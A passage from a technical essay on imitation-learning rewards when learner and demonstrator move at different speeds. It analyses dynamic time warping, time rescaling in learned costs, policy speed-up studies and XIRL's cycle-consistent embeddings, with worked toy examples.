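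But completing the task doesn't score best under either version. Turning back at 3 gives a total penalty of only 3, whichever distance the designer uses. Going on to the object removes the gap of 1 between the learner's furthest frame and the demonstrator's 4, but the learner then passes through 3 twice, once in each direction, and each of those frames adds 1. The total penalty therefore rises by 1. DTW removes the penalty for being late but leaves a small one for having more frames than the demonstrator.

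How much this matters depends on the sampling rate. Suppose a camera records both agents twice as often, so that the demonstrator moves 1 unit between frames and the learner moves half a unit. With absolute distance, the penalty for doing the task is still 4, but the lowest penalty for turning back early is now 3.5, at position 3½. The learner stops short by half the distance that the demonstrator covers between frames. That gap is small at ordinary video rates, but it could still make the learner just miss an object it needs to touch. Where states are positions, the designer can avoid the problem by filling in the demonstrator's halfway points. The penalty is then 0 for doing the task and 1 for turning back at 3.

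DTW also gives long phases of a demonstration more weight than short ones. The demonstrator on the line touches the object for a single frame, so missing the touch adds very little to the learner's DTW distance. If the demonstrator stayed there for $n$ frames, a learner that reached the object could match all of them to its one frame at 4, and its total distance would still be 4. A learner that turned back at 3 would add 1 for each of those frames, for a total of $n + 2$, which is more than 4 once $n$ is at least 3. In manipulation, the task often depends on short phases, such as the moment a gripper closes.

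Designers often limit how far apart in time matched frames can be. The Sakoe-Chiba band, which Pathak and colleagues describe as a way of preventing "pathological alignments" and saving computation, allows frame $i$ to match frame $j$ only if $|i - j| \le w$. For two sequences of equal length, a band of width 0 matches frames by time step. In the line example, with the demonstrator's wait included, the cost of the task falls to 4 only when $w$ is at least 3. At $w = 2$ it is 6, while the cost of turning back at 3 is still 3. A band that is too narrow for the difference in speed brings back part of the penalty for lateness.

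### Choosing a target while the robot is still moving

$D(M,N)$ is available only after the episode ends, but a controller needs a target at every step. Pathak and colleagues handle this with a moving window. At each step, their algorithm uses DTW to compare the robot's recent history with stretches of the reference that end anywhere from the current target to $W$ frames after it. The end point with the lowest DTW cost becomes the new target, so the target never moves backwards.

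They tested this on simulated handwriting with various disturbances. Under every disturbance, its tracking error on periodic shapes was lower than that of an earlier way of choosing targets, though in one case by only 3 per cent. The error was itself a DTW distance, so lateness didn't count against either method.

If the moving window were used as a reward, the learner could again hold the clock at 0 by standing still, since a history of zeros matches the start of the reference perfectly. The controller doesn't have this problem because a learned motion plan supplies the velocity that drives the robot forward, and the target only corrects its course. A reinforcement learner has no such plan, and the window drops full DTW's requirement that every frame of the demonstration have a match.

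### When the routes differ

DTW also relies on its distance measure to match the right moments. Arduengo, Colomé and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian-Process-based Robot Learning from Demonstration*, give the example of placing objects on shelves at different heights. If DTW uses spatial distance, it may match the end of a movement to the low shelf with a point halfway up to the high shelf, which is only the middle of the task.

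They proposed aligning such demonstrations by the share of the path covered so far:

$$\zeta_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(s_j, s_{j-1})}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} d(s_j, s_{j-1})}$$

The index rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. It does not depend on speed, because an agent that pauses covers no distance, and it matches the two shelf movements regardless of how high they go.

This is a sensible way to align demonstrations that have all succeeded, which is what Arduengo and colleagues used it for. It would make a poor reward, because the index is divided by the length of the agent's own path and so doesn't measure how far the agent went. On the line, the demonstrator's index runs through 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. A learner that turns back at 2 covers 4 units instead of 8, but its index runs through the same values. Warping on the index alone would give this learner a perfect score, while it would penalize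 a learner that did the task by 1/8 for each of its four in-between frames.

### Warping in recent robot learning

More recent work uses DTW to train policies directly from demonstrations, without a reward. *SURE* (Zhang, Choo and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and returns a short run of actions. The usual loss compares each predicted action with the demonstrator's action at the same step. If one demonstrator approaches a cup slowly and then grasps it quickly, and another moves at an even pace throughout, that loss penalises the difference in timing as though it were a mistake.

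Zhang and colleagues add up the actions in each run to get a path and compare the predicted and demonstrated paths with soft-DTW. This variant replaces the minimum in the recurrence with

$$\text{softmin}(z_1, z_2, z_3) = -\tau \log \sum_{m=1}^{3} e^{-z_m/\tau}$$

An ordinary minimum switches abruptly from one neighbouring cell to another, which is awkward for gradient-based training. The soft version blends all three smoothly and approaches the ordinary minimum as $\tau$ gets smaller. The loss also includes a term for the distance between the two end points, which penalises movements that finish in the wrong place, while still allowing differences in timing. DTW already matches the final frames, but their distance is only one entry in a long sum, so it makes sense to give it more weight.

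On one standard set of simulated tasks, the model succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time with this loss and 97.4 per cent without it. In a version with a simpler output stage, the figures were 96.8 and 94.4 per cent. Both gains are small, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated their method with a single random seed. They also report no run that keeps the warping but drops the end-point term, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from warping. The step-by-step loss remains in place throughout, with the larger weight, so the method softens matching by time step more than it replaces it.

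*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect. It introduces a score for quickly predicting how well a robot model will perform. The score measures whether recordings that are close together in the model's image and text features also show similar arm movements, and it uses DTW to compare the movements. To test whether DTW mattered, the researchers recomputed the scores of 12 models by comparing frame $t$ of one recording with frame $t$ of the other.

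Warping raised the average score by 1.2 per cent for movements of 7 steps and by 34.1 per cent for movements of 220 steps, or about 15 seconds. Xie and colleagues attribute the larger increase to the greater variation in speed in longer movements. This also fits a constant difference in pace, which would widen the timing gap with every step. But warping barely changed the correlation between the scores and the models' success rates, which at 220 steps was 0.610 with warping and 0.617 without, because it raised every model's score by roughly the same proportion.

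The choice still matters for a reward. An error that raises or lowers every score alike doesn't change a ranking of models, but a learner in training compares its own possible behaviours, and the time index doesn't affect those alike. In the line example, replacing the time index with DTW cuts the penalty for doing the task from 14 to 4, while the penalty for turning back at 2 stays at 4 and the penalty for never moving stays at 8.

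## Rescaling time by a constant factor

DTW can match every frame separately, but only after the episode ends. If the learner is slower by a constant factor, a single number can correct the timing, and the designer can set it before the robot moves. *Learning Time-Invariant Reward Functions through Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Davchev, Bechtle and colleagues, 2021) builds such a number into a reward learned from demonstrations. The number works like the proportional mapping on the line, except that it shifts the weights of a learned cost instead of the demonstrator's frames.

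### A cost with a weight for each moment

The method they adapted was a year old. Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, taught a robot arm to move objects by learning a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost measures how far the object is from its goal at each step, and learned weights determine how much each coordinate matters at that step:

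$$C = \sum_t \sum_k \psi_{t,k}\,(z_{t,k} - g_k)^2$$

Here $z_{t,k}$ is coordinate $k$ of the object at step $t$, $g_k$ is the same coordinate at the goal, and $\psi_{t,k}$ is the weight. The weights contain everything the robot learned from the demonstrations about the course of the movement, since the demonstrator's frames don't appear in the formula.

One of Davchev and colleagues' tasks shows why the weights might need to change over time. An arm has to carry an object forward and then lower it onto a table. If the arm starts lowering too soon, the object gets stuck at the table's corner. A cost could produce the right movement by weighting the forward distance heavily at first and the height heavily later.

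A separate weight for every step means a lot of weights in a long task, so Das and colleagues also tried building the weights from a small number of smooth bumps, known as radial basis functions (RBFs). In the form that Davchev and colleagues used, each bump has a learned height:

$$\psi_k(t) = \sum_j \omega_{j,k}\, e^{-b(t-\mu_j)^2}$$

Bump $j$ peaks at time $\mu_j$ with height $\omega_{j,k}$, and the positive constant $b$ determines how narrow it is. The peaks are evenly spaced over the episode.

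The weights depend on elapsed time, however fast the arm moves. Suppose the robot has learned from motions that last 4 seconds, and the emphasis in the cost shifts from forward distance to height after 2 seconds. If the arm gets 6 seconds and moves at an even pace, it is only a third of the way along when the cost begins to favour going down. After 4 seconds the last of the bumps in the weights has passed, and the cost soon stops depending on the object's position. If the arm gets only 2 seconds, the episode ends just as height begins to matter.

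Researchers still use weights that vary with time. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to use a single cost with such weights to explain how different people reach for things from different starting postures.

### Learning the weights in two loops

Both teams learn the weights by planning with the current cost function, comparing the plan with a demonstration, and correcting the cost function. This requires a differentiable model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

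For each demonstration, the algorithm takes the final state as the goal and starts with a plan in which every action is zero. The inner loop predicts the trajectory that the actions $u$ would produce and changes them so as to lower the cost:

$$u_{\text{new}} = u - \alpha \nabla_u C_\phi(\hat\tau, g)$$

where $\hat\tau$ is the predicted trajectory, $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the cost and $\alpha$ is a step size. The outer loop predicts the trajectory again with the new actions, measures its distance $\mathcal{L}$ from the demonstration and adjusts the parameters, with a step size $\eta$ of its own:

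$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta \nabla_\phi\, \mathcal{L}(\hat\tau(u_{\text{new}}), \tau_{\text{demo}})$$

Since the new actions depend on $\phi$, the second gradient has to pass back through the first update. It measures how a small change to a weight would have changed the plan. Das and colleagues compared this method with an older algorithm that keeps the two loops separate. In simulated reaching and placing, the older algorithm swung between good and bad solutions, while theirs settled on a good one.

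For $\mathcal{L}$, Das and colleagues chose the squared distance between the plan and the demonstration at each time step, which is again time-step matching. Davchev and colleagues, who adopted the two loops, apparently kept it. This choice is fairly harmless here because the plan has exactly as many steps as the demonstration, so a perfect match is possible as long as the arm can move as fast as the demonstrator did. Time-step matching causes problems later, when the arm has to do the task in a different length of time.

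### Moving the weights with the motion

Davchev and colleagues multiply each time stamp by a factor

$$\lambda = \frac{|\tau_{\text{base}}|}{|\hat\tau|}$$

where $|\tau_{\text{base}}|$ is a base duration taken from the demonstrations and $|\hat\tau|$ is the duration that the designer wants. The cost becomes

$$C_\phi(\lambda x, \hat\tau, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\tau}\left[\omega\, e^{-b(\lambda x - \mu)^2}(\hat\tau - g)^2\right]$$

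with $x$ for the time stamp and the average taken over the trajectory. With a base duration of 4 seconds and a desired duration of 6, $\lambda$ is 2/3. A bump that peaked at 2 seconds now peaks at 3, which is again halfway through, and it becomes one and a half times as wide. With a desired duration of 2 seconds, $\lambda$ is 2 and the same bump peaks at 1 second. For the slow learner on the line, $\lambda$ would be 4/8, which gives the $t/2$ of the proportional mapping.

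The factor also helps during training. The algorithm calculates $\lambda$ separately for each demonstration, so a 3-second demonstration and a 5-second one adjust the same weights at the same fraction of their duration.

The team also tried a less structured cost, a neural network with a single hidden layer of 16 units that takes the rescaled time $\lambda x$ and the squared distance from the goal as inputs. It needed more data than the bumps, and five updates of the actions for each plan instead of one. For comparison, they trained the same network without the time input.

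### Inserting a peg and placing an object

Davchev and colleagues tested these costs on a simulated arm with seven joints, which had to place an object on the table and insert a peg into a hole. They used at most 12 demonstrations, some lasting about 3 seconds and the others about 5.

On the training tasks, the agent using fixed-time bumps inserted every peg and placed objects with an error of 0.4 cm, slightly better than the 0.5 cm with rescaled bumps. The fixed-time cost therefore worked on the tasks used for training, even though the demonstrations differed in speed.

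The tests used five durations between 2 and 6 seconds, with 30 goal positions for each, making 150 runs. A third of the goals lay within about 1 cm of the centre of the training goals, and the rest were about 3 or 5 cm away. The researchers trained each cost with three random seeds and averaged the results.

| Cost | Successful peg insertions | Placing error |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps at fixed times | 22.2% | 4.08 cm |
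| Bumps at fixed times, demonstrations aligned with DTW | 25.1% | 5.88 cm |
| Network without a clock | 32.4% | 4.10 cm |
| Bumps at rescaled times | 59.3% | 1.08 cm |
| Network with rescaled time | 70.2% | 0.96 cm |

Most of the goals were unlike those in training, so these averages reflect unfamiliar positions as well as unfamiliar speeds. The nearest goals give a cleaner test of speed. On those, the fixed-time bumps inserted the peg in 26 per cent of runs and the rescaled bumps in 86 per cent. On goals further out, the rescaled bumps' success rate fell to 44 and 48 per cent, while the network with rescaled time succeeded in 74 and 59 per cent of runs. The rescaled bumps did better than the network on the nearest goals, so the network's overall lead comes from its higher success rate at unfamiliar positions.

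The network without a clock did less than half as well at inserting pegs as the same network with rescaled time, even though a cost that ignores time can't be early or late. Both tasks require different movements at different stages, and a cost based only on distance from the goal gives little indication of which stage the arm has reached. For these tasks, at least, rescaling time worked much better than leaving it out.

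DTW's small lead over the plain fixed-time cost is doubtful. Davchev and colleagues report success rates of 26, 10.67 and 39 per cent for the plain cost at the three distances. These average 25.2 per cent, but they print 22.2. If the 39 should be a 30, the printed average is right. DTW therefore led by either three percentage points or nothing. The rescaled costs were at least 34 points ahead of both, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main result.

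### Why aligning the demonstrations is not enough

DTW helped little, even though differences in timing were the problem. Davchev and colleagues used it to prepare the data before training the fixed-time cost. They picked a slow demonstration, lasting 5.2 seconds, as the reference and warped the others to fit it.

This removes the disagreement between demonstrations, since all of them now reach each stage at the same time stamp. But the cost learned from them has its bumps spread over 5.2 seconds. The arm receives five commands a second, so the bumps cover 26 steps, while a 2-second test has only 10. Because the cost does not adjust to the new deadline, the arm gets through little more than the first third of the schedule, and the weights for the end of the task are never used. Gupta and colleagues' alternating procedure had the same problem, since it too applied DTW only to the training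 data.

DTW even increased the placing error from 4.08 to 5.88 cm. Davchev and colleagues found the method very sensitive to the choice of reference, and a slow reference may be part of the reason. Without alignment, the fixed-time cost learned roughly the average speed of the demonstrations, about 4 seconds for the task, which is in the middle of the test range. With alignment, it used a duration of 5.2 seconds.

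The comparison leaves out an obvious combination, which is to align the demonstrations with DTW and then rescale the learned cost by $\lambda$ at deployment. DTW would handle demonstrators who speed up and slow down at different points, which a single factor can't do, and $\lambda$ would handle the new deadline. Davchev and colleagues tested DTW only with a cost that couldn't be rescaled, so their result shows that alignment alone is insufficient but doesn't rule out that it helps.

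### One factor for the whole episode

$\lambda$ depends only on two durations, so it puts each bump at the same fraction of every episode. If the arm is slow in only one part of the task, as the learner on the line was when it dragged something home, the weights come late in one place and early in another. Davchev and colleagues describe speed variation only in the total duration, so their experiments don't show how much an uneven pace would hurt. They leave handling "multiple control frequencies within a single execution" to future work.

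As with proportional mapping, the designer has to know the duration in advance. This is fine for a planner working to a deadline but more awkward for a learner that is still finding out how fast it can do the task, because $\lambda$ would have to change as the learner improves.

Recordings of people operating grippers suggest that uneven differences are common. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* describes a network trained on two kinds of demonstration. In one kind, an operator controls a robot remotely. In the other, a person moves a handheld gripper, which is usually faster. Given a path and the camera images along it, the network predicts how fast each kind of demonstrator would travel along each part. A new clock for the path then follows from the predicted speed $\hat v$:

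$$\hat t(s) = \int_0^s \frac{ds'}{\hat v(s')}$$

where $s$ is the distance covered so far. Rescaling by a constant is the special case in which $\hat v$ is the recorded speed multiplied by the same $\lambda$ everywhere.

The researchers used the network to estimate the handheld pace along paths recorded by remote control. The arm's speed rose by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases, but only by a factor of 1.28 between them. Remote operators had slowed down more than necessary to open or close the gripper. No single $\lambda$ could reproduce both changes. A factor of 1.28 would keep some of the hesitation, and a factor of 1.57 would move the arm between objects faster than the handheld demonstrators did.

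The practical difference was moderate. On 120 simulated tasks, a policy trained with the learned clocks succeeded in 60.8 per cent of episodes at 2.38 times the original speed. A policy trained on the recorded timing and then sped up uniformly succeeded in 53.0 per cent at 2.48 times. Across the four speeds tested, the average gain was 4.9 percentage points. Uniform acceleration was better than no acceleration, partly because the tasks had time limits. A constant factor can therefore be an adequate approximation even where the true relationship is uneven.

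### When speed is part of the skill

A more basic objection to making a reward independent of speed is that a slow performance may not be the same task as a fast one. If an arm follows a path at $c$ times the original speed, its velocities are $c$ times as large and its accelerations $c^2$ times. At half speed, the arm needs only a quarter of the force to accelerate its own mass, but it needs the same force to support the weight of an object it carries, and friction changes in yet another way. A ball thrown at half speed travels roughly a quarter as far, but a cost function that rescaled time and compared only the arm's positions would give both throws the same score.

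Robots that press on things often face this problem. In *Imitation learning for variable speed motion generation over multiple actions* (2021), Saigusa, Sasagawa and colleagues trained a small arm to write the letters A, B and C in whatever time the operator requested. At low speeds, friction could stop the stroke unless the arm pushed harder. The team compared four network designs. The best wrote legible letters in 100 of 135 trials (74 per cent), while the others each succeeded in less than 30 per cent. Two of the weaker designs received the requested time only at their last recurrent layer, and they mostly failed when that time was long. The researchers' explanation was that these two had not learned how friction varies with speed. In the best design, a slower letter was "not simply a linear expansion" of a faster one, because the forces at the joints also changed.

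Yamane, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Refinement of Accelerated Demonstrations via Incremental Iterative Reference Learning Control*, tested replaying a real robot arm's commands faster. An operator slowly demonstrated erasing an arc from a flat whiteboard, erasing one from a curved surface and inserting a peg. The researchers kept only every $n$th command and played these back at the usual rate. On the flat board at ten times the original speed, the DTW distance between the eraser's path and the demonstrated one was 5.5. DTW doesn't count lateness, so this distance mostly reflects a change in the path itself.

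The team then ran the commands repeatedly, and after each run the algorithm compared the arm's actual path with the original and shifted the commands to compensate. It started at twice the original speed and worked upwards. At ten times the original speed, the distance on the flat board was down to 0.4. Policies trained on the corrected demonstrations of the peg task inserted the peg every time.

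This is evidence against copying commands at a faster rate, but it is weaker evidence against rescaling a reward. The arm could follow almost the same path at ten times the speed once it had suitable commands. A reward that scores positions doesn't specify the commands, and Davchev and colleagues' planner works out new ones for each duration from its model of the arm. *SAIL* takes a related precaution without using a reward. Its policy learns to predict the positions the robot actually reached in the demonstrations, since these depend less on the controller than the positions the operator commanded.

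Matching positions isn't always enough, though. An eraser can trace the right arc but press too lightly to remove the ink, or hard enough to damage the board. A reward for such a task has to depend on force or the state of the board, and a designer who includes force can't rescale force by the same $\lambda$ as time.

### Two tests of policies at higher speeds

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, compared an expert and a learner at matched speeds. In their simulated task, a humanoid robot picks up a small parcel, turns it by 90 degrees and slides it into an opening with 10 mm to spare on each side. The expert, a hand-written program, produced 297 successful demonstrations at speeds from half to twice the nominal speed. The speed factor applied to every movement after the grasp, while the grasp always took the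 same time. The learner predicts actions in long chunks, and its inputs included the speed factor and the current phase of the task.

At nominal speed, the expert and the learner both completed all 100 test episodes. At 1.5 times that speed the expert completed 99 and the learner 91, and at double speed the expert completed 84 and the learner 53. Of the learner's 47 failures at double speed, 35 were misaligned insertions and 10 were jams, while all 16 of the expert's failures were jams. The learner failed this often even though its training data included demonstrations at double speed and it was given the target speed. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 297 raised its success rate from 27 to 100 per cent at nominal speed, but only from 46 to 53 per cent at double speed.

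The arm's joints typically peaked at only about 11 per cent of their maximum speed. Enwerem and colleagues could not isolate the cause. When the expert's movement took over after the learner's grasp, successes rose only from 53 to 64, compared with 95 when the expert also did the grasping. Part of the problem may have been how the parcel sat in the hand after the learner's grasp. Other learners in the study showed a less consistent pattern, and one did better at 1.5 times the nominal speed than at nominal speed. The comparison covers only one task, but it shows that a learner that always succeeds at one speed can fail at another.

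Li and colleagues studied a different failure, which occurs in policies trained on demonstrations that were sped up after recording. To double the speed, a program adds each pair of consecutive commands together. If the sum exceeds what the controller can carry out in one period, the controller cuts it short. The training data then pair a command with a movement that the robot won't complete, and the policy ends up in a state it wasn't trained on.

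In a task that involved moving a can, 30 per cent of commands were impossible in this way at 1.5 times the original speed, 60 per cent at twice and 72 per cent at three times. Policies retrained on these data succeeded in 87, 60 and 1 per cent of episodes, compared with 92 per cent at the original speed. To avoid this, Li and colleagues merge commands only while their sum stays within the limit. Merging at most two commands at a time sped up the can task by a factor of 1.25, with a success rate of 96 per cent.

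The share of impossible commands does not fully explain the results. One way of choosing which commands to merge broke the limit as often and by as much as the uniform 1.5-times version, but still did 34 points worse. The share also cannot explain the results on the parcel task, where the expert performed the demonstrations at each speed and there were no merged commands to cut short.

Li and colleagues also applied the idea to a simulated humanoid that follows recorded human movements. At each moment, the program speeds up the recording by

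$$s_t = \min\left(k_{\max},\; \min_j \frac{\bar v_j}{|v_j(t)|}\right)$$

where $v_j(t)$ is the speed of joint $j$ in the recording, $\bar v_j$ is the highest speed allowed for that joint and $k_{\max}$ is an overall cap. Slow passages get a large speed-up and fast ones a small one. At an average of 2.3 times the original speed, the robot followed 71 per cent of 429 clips without falling or straying too far. With a constant factor of 2 it managed 51 per cent. The two conditions differ slightly in speed, but the researchers also ran a version with the same 2.3-times average in which they shuffled the places where the recording sped up, and its success rate was 52 per cent. The advantage evidently came from where the extra speed went.

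Both studies tested policies, not learned rewards. Enwerem and colleagues' main learner copied the expert's actions, and the humanoid in the other study used an existing controller without retraining. The results give good reason to doubt that one factor will produce sound commands at every speed, but they don't show what a policy optimised for a rescaled cost would do, because neither study trained one. Davchev and colleagues' tests come closer, and even in those, success with the rescaled bumps fell from every peg inserted in training to 86 per cent on the nearest test goals, where little but the speed had changed.

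## Agents of different shapes on one sweeping task

Rescaling time by a constant factor works only if the designer knows how long the learner will take. Zakka and colleagues avoided this problem by using a reward that doesn't depend on time. Their method, XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning), learns to recognize progress on a task from videos of several agents, then rewards a new agent for getting closer to the finished state. They tested it mainly on X-MAGICAL, their own benchmark, in which four agents with different bodies do the same task at very different speeds.

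### Three sticks and a gripper

X-MAGICAL is a flat simulated world seen from above. The agent starts below a row of three randomly spaced blocks and has to push them all into a pink zone at the top. Three of the four agents are sticks that differ only in length, and the fourth is a round gripper with two arms that open and close. The long stick can sweep all the blocks at once, but the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time.

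To produce demonstrations, Zakka and colleagues trained a policy for each agent on the true reward, the fraction of blocks inside the zone. They ran each policy until they had 1,000 successful episodes and threw away the failures.

| Agent | Mean length (frames) | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 48.0 | 28.5 | 59% |
| Medium stick | 59.9 | 27.9 | 47% |
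| Short stick | 81.7 | 35.0 | 43% |
| Gripper | 110.8 | 39.8 | 36% |

On average the gripper takes 2.3 times as long as the long stick. Pace also varies widely among demonstrations by the same type of agent, presumably because of chance and where the blocks started. A long-stick demonstration one standard deviation above the mean has 76.5 frames, almost four times as many as one a standard deviation below it. A time-index reward would therefore pair the wrong frames even if the demonstrator and the learner were both long sticks. The pen videos varied less in length, with standard deviations between 8 and 24 per cent of the mean for each hand or tool.

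XIRL removes time from the reward, but each episode on the benchmark still has a step limit, which is 50 for the long stick and 100 for the other agents. The average gripper demonstration is longer than 100 frames, so the recordings must have run under a looser limit. A gripper that worked at the demonstrators' average pace would run out of time under any reward.

### Matching a frame to another video and back

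XIRL trains its embedding with temporal cycle consistency (TCC), which Dwibedi and colleagues introduced in 2019. Under TCC, matching a frame to another video and then back should lead to the original frame. Training requires no labels for which frames match or which agent appears in each video.

For each video in a training batch, the algorithm takes 40 frames spread over its length, and a network turns each frame into a list of 32 numbers. Let $V_i^t$ be the embedding of frame $t$ in video $i$. The algorithm looks for its "soft nearest neighbour" in another video, $j$. This is a weighted average of all the frames in $j$, in which the closest frames count most:

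$$\tilde V = \sum_k \alpha_k V_j^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert V_i^t - V_j^k \rVert^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\lVert V_i^t - V_j^m \rVert^2}}$$

Like soft-DTW, the average changes smoothly, which suits gradient-based training.

The algorithm then makes the return trip. It compares $\tilde V$ with every frame of the original video and calculates the index at which it expects to land:

$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde V - V_i^k \rVert^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\lVert \tilde V - V_i^m \rVert^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_k \beta_k\, k$$

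The loss for this frame is $(\mu - t)^2$, the squared distance between the trip's start and end indices. Training minimises this loss averaged over frames and pairs of videos.

Both $\mu$ and $t$ are positions in video $i$. The loss never compares an index in one video with an index in the other, so the two videos can run at different speeds. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, paired time steps that had the same index in both videos.

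The agents on the line show what an embedding needs to satisfy this rule. The demonstrator's five frames are at positions 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, and the slower learner's nine are at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Suppose the embedding is the agent's position, and only the closest frames count, with ties sharing the weight. Counting from 0, the demonstrator's frame 1 is at position 2. It matches the learner's two frames at position 2, which match the demonstrator's frames 1 and 3 equally, so the expected index is 2 instead of 1. Every demonstrator frame returns, on average, to index 2, and the squared errors add up to 10. An embedding that gave every frame the same vector would get the same total.

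Position alone therefore can't distinguish the way out from the way back. If the embedding also records whether the agent has touched the object, and gives that enough weight, each demonstrator frame has one exact match in the learner's video and returns to its own index. The total error falls to 0 even though the learner takes twice as long. TCC also needs no decoders to prevent the embedding from collapsing, because frames couldn't return to their own indices if the embedding discarded everything.

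The rule can still fail where a video doesn't change. If a demonstrator pauses for ten identical frames, all ten return to the same index, and no embedding of single images can remove the error. The error is harmless if the frames are identical. But if they differ in some trivial way that other videos share, the network may learn to encode that difference to reduce the error.

### Distance to the finished state

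Once the embedding network $\phi$ has finished training, Zakka and colleagues freeze it. They embed the last frame of every demonstration and take the average, $g$, as the goal. The reward in state $s$ is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\, \lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert_2^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the average distance between a demonstration's first frame and the goal, which keeps the numbers in a convenient range. The policy itself doesn't use images. It receives the positions of the agent and the blocks, while the camera image serves only to calculate the reward.

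The formula does not depend on $t$, and the learner has no demonstrator trajectory to fall behind. The task of delivering three objects, where DTW failed, shows the difference. Suppose again that the learner delivers one object every 8 steps, and that the embedding is the number of objects delivered. The squared distance to the goal is 9 for the first eight frames, 4 for the next eight, 1 for the eight after that, and then 0, for a total penalty of 112. Over the same period, a learner that never moves gets a penalty of 225, and one that waits and delivers a single object on the last step, which was the best behaviour under DTW, gets 220. Doing the whole task is now the best option, and a learner that could do it faster would get a smaller penalty.

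In Davchev and colleagues' peg task, distance from the goal was not enough to tell which stage the arm had reached. XIRL also needs that information, and TCC is supposed to build it into the embedding.

### Steps with no counterpart

TCC relies on two agents passing through some corresponding states, however differently they do the task. In the sweeping task, as in the pen task, the beginning and end correspond, but the middle is harder to match. When the gripper has delivered one block and left two in place, no frame of a long stick sweeping up all three blocks together looks the same.

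TCC can match frames that look different, as long as its embedding places corresponding frames close together. For example, an embedding that measured the average distance from the blocks to the zone would match the moment when the gripper has delivered one of the three blocks to the moment when the long stick has pushed all three a third of the way. Both agents reduce that average as they work, so a frame could be matched to the other video and back again without much error. It is unclear whether the trained network measures anything like this, but it would explain how a method based on matching frames can work for agents that take different routes.

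### How well the rewards taught the agents

Zakka and colleagues ran two experiments on the benchmark. In the easier one, the demonstrations included some by an agent with the learner's own body. In the harder one, they trained the embedding on three of the agents and used it to teach the fourth, repeating this for each agent. They trained every policy with five random seeds, and each evaluation covered 50 episodes.

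In both experiments, agents learned faster with XIRL's reward than with the other learned rewards, which included a classifier that recognises final frames and re-implementations of Gupta and colleagues' and Sermanet and colleagues' embeddings. They also learned at least as fast with XIRL's reward as with the true reward, which stays at zero until the first block reaches the zone and so gives no guidance at the start. The shading on the learning curves covers only half a standard deviation on each side, so the methods look a little better separated than they would in a conventional plot.

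The slower agents still needed more practice. Training ran for 75,000 steps with the long stick, 225,000 with the medium stick and 500,000 with the short stick and the gripper.

Zakka and colleagues also compared TCC with SimCLR, a general method for training image networks that doesn't use time. On the medium stick, SimCLR embeddings did badly whether they were trained on the benchmark's images or only on ordinary photographs. The researchers concluded that learning from the demonstrations and matching over time were both necessary. But XIRL's network was trained on photographs and then on the demonstrations, while neither SimCLR version was trained on both, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the matching contributed.

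In the third experiment, Zakka and colleagues trained an embedding on real videos of people pushing a puck, then used it to teach a simulated robot arm to do the same. The arm learned faster this way than from the task's own sparse reward or from Reinforcement Learning with Videos, an earlier method that requires people to label matching human and robot frames. The comparison with the earlier method is rough because they copied its curve from its paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

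It is also unclear whether the arm learned from the XIRL reward alone. Zakka and colleagues say that their policies learn without the environment's reward, although a designer could combine the two. But *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) lists XIRL among the methods that use an environment reward to improve performance.

### What the comparison leaves open

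The time-contrastive baseline also based its reward on distance to the goal, so the experiment with held-out agents compares embeddings and does not isolate the effect of the time-index reward. XIRL's better results are evidence that TCC trains a better embedding than the time-contrastive method does.

The invariant-feature baseline, based on Gupta and colleagues' system, comes slightly closer to testing time-based matching. During training, it paired frames from different agents by time, on the assumption that all the agents work at the same rate. But Zakka and colleagues took evenly spaced frames from each video, so the pairs probably matched equal fractions of the two videos, as proportional mapping does, rather than equal frame numbers. For a gripper and a long stick, being halfway through the video is a poor guide to what has happened to the blocks.

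Even so, this baseline also differed from XIRL in needing decoders and in having to stop training early to avoid collapse, and its description does not specify the reward. If the reward was distance to the goal, the poor result is evidence only against matching by time in the training pairs, not in the reward. A clean test would use one embedding for all learners, give some the time-index reward and others the goal-distance reward, and vary how much slower they are than the demonstrator.

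### When the finish looks like the start

Unlike the time index, distance to the goal works poorly when a task ends where it begins. The task on the line begins and ends at position 0, so a learner that never moves is always at the goal if distance is measured by position alone. It gets a penalty of 0, while a learner that does the task gets a penalty of 44. A time-index reward at least encouraged the learner to go halfway. The scale factor would also fail, because $\kappa$ is the distance from start to finish and the formula would divide by zero.

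Recording touch in the embedding can fix this. Suppose touching the object shifts the embedding by $w$, perpendicular to position, so that each frame before the touch adds $w^2$ to the squared distance. A learner that does the task in 8 steps has four frames before the touch, for a total of $44 + 4w^2$. One that never moves has nine, for a total of $9w^2$. Doing the task is therefore better than staying still once $w$ exceeds about 3. In an episode of 16 steps, this threshold falls to about 1.8, because an idle agent keeps adding $w^2$ per frame after the other has finished and stopped adding any penalty.

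The sweeping task avoids the difficulty because the blocks start outside the zone and end inside it. The pen task is harder because the pens are already in one container halfway through. Zakka and colleagues trained an embedding on videos of this task and calculated its reward for a hand that stopped after the first container. The reward was roughly half that for a complete performance. They chose that video as an illustration and trained no robot on the reward, so the result shows only that the embedding can distinguish the two containers.

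This kind of partial credit makes the reward useful early in training, but the wrong behaviour can also earn it. In a simulated drawer task, an arm that collided with the drawer instead of opening it still received some reward for moving in the right direction. Zakka and colleagues count this as an advantage over the environment's reward, which was zero. It is an advantage as long as opening the drawer scores clearly higher and the arm can progress from colliding with the drawer to opening it.

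### Which parts of the scene to measure

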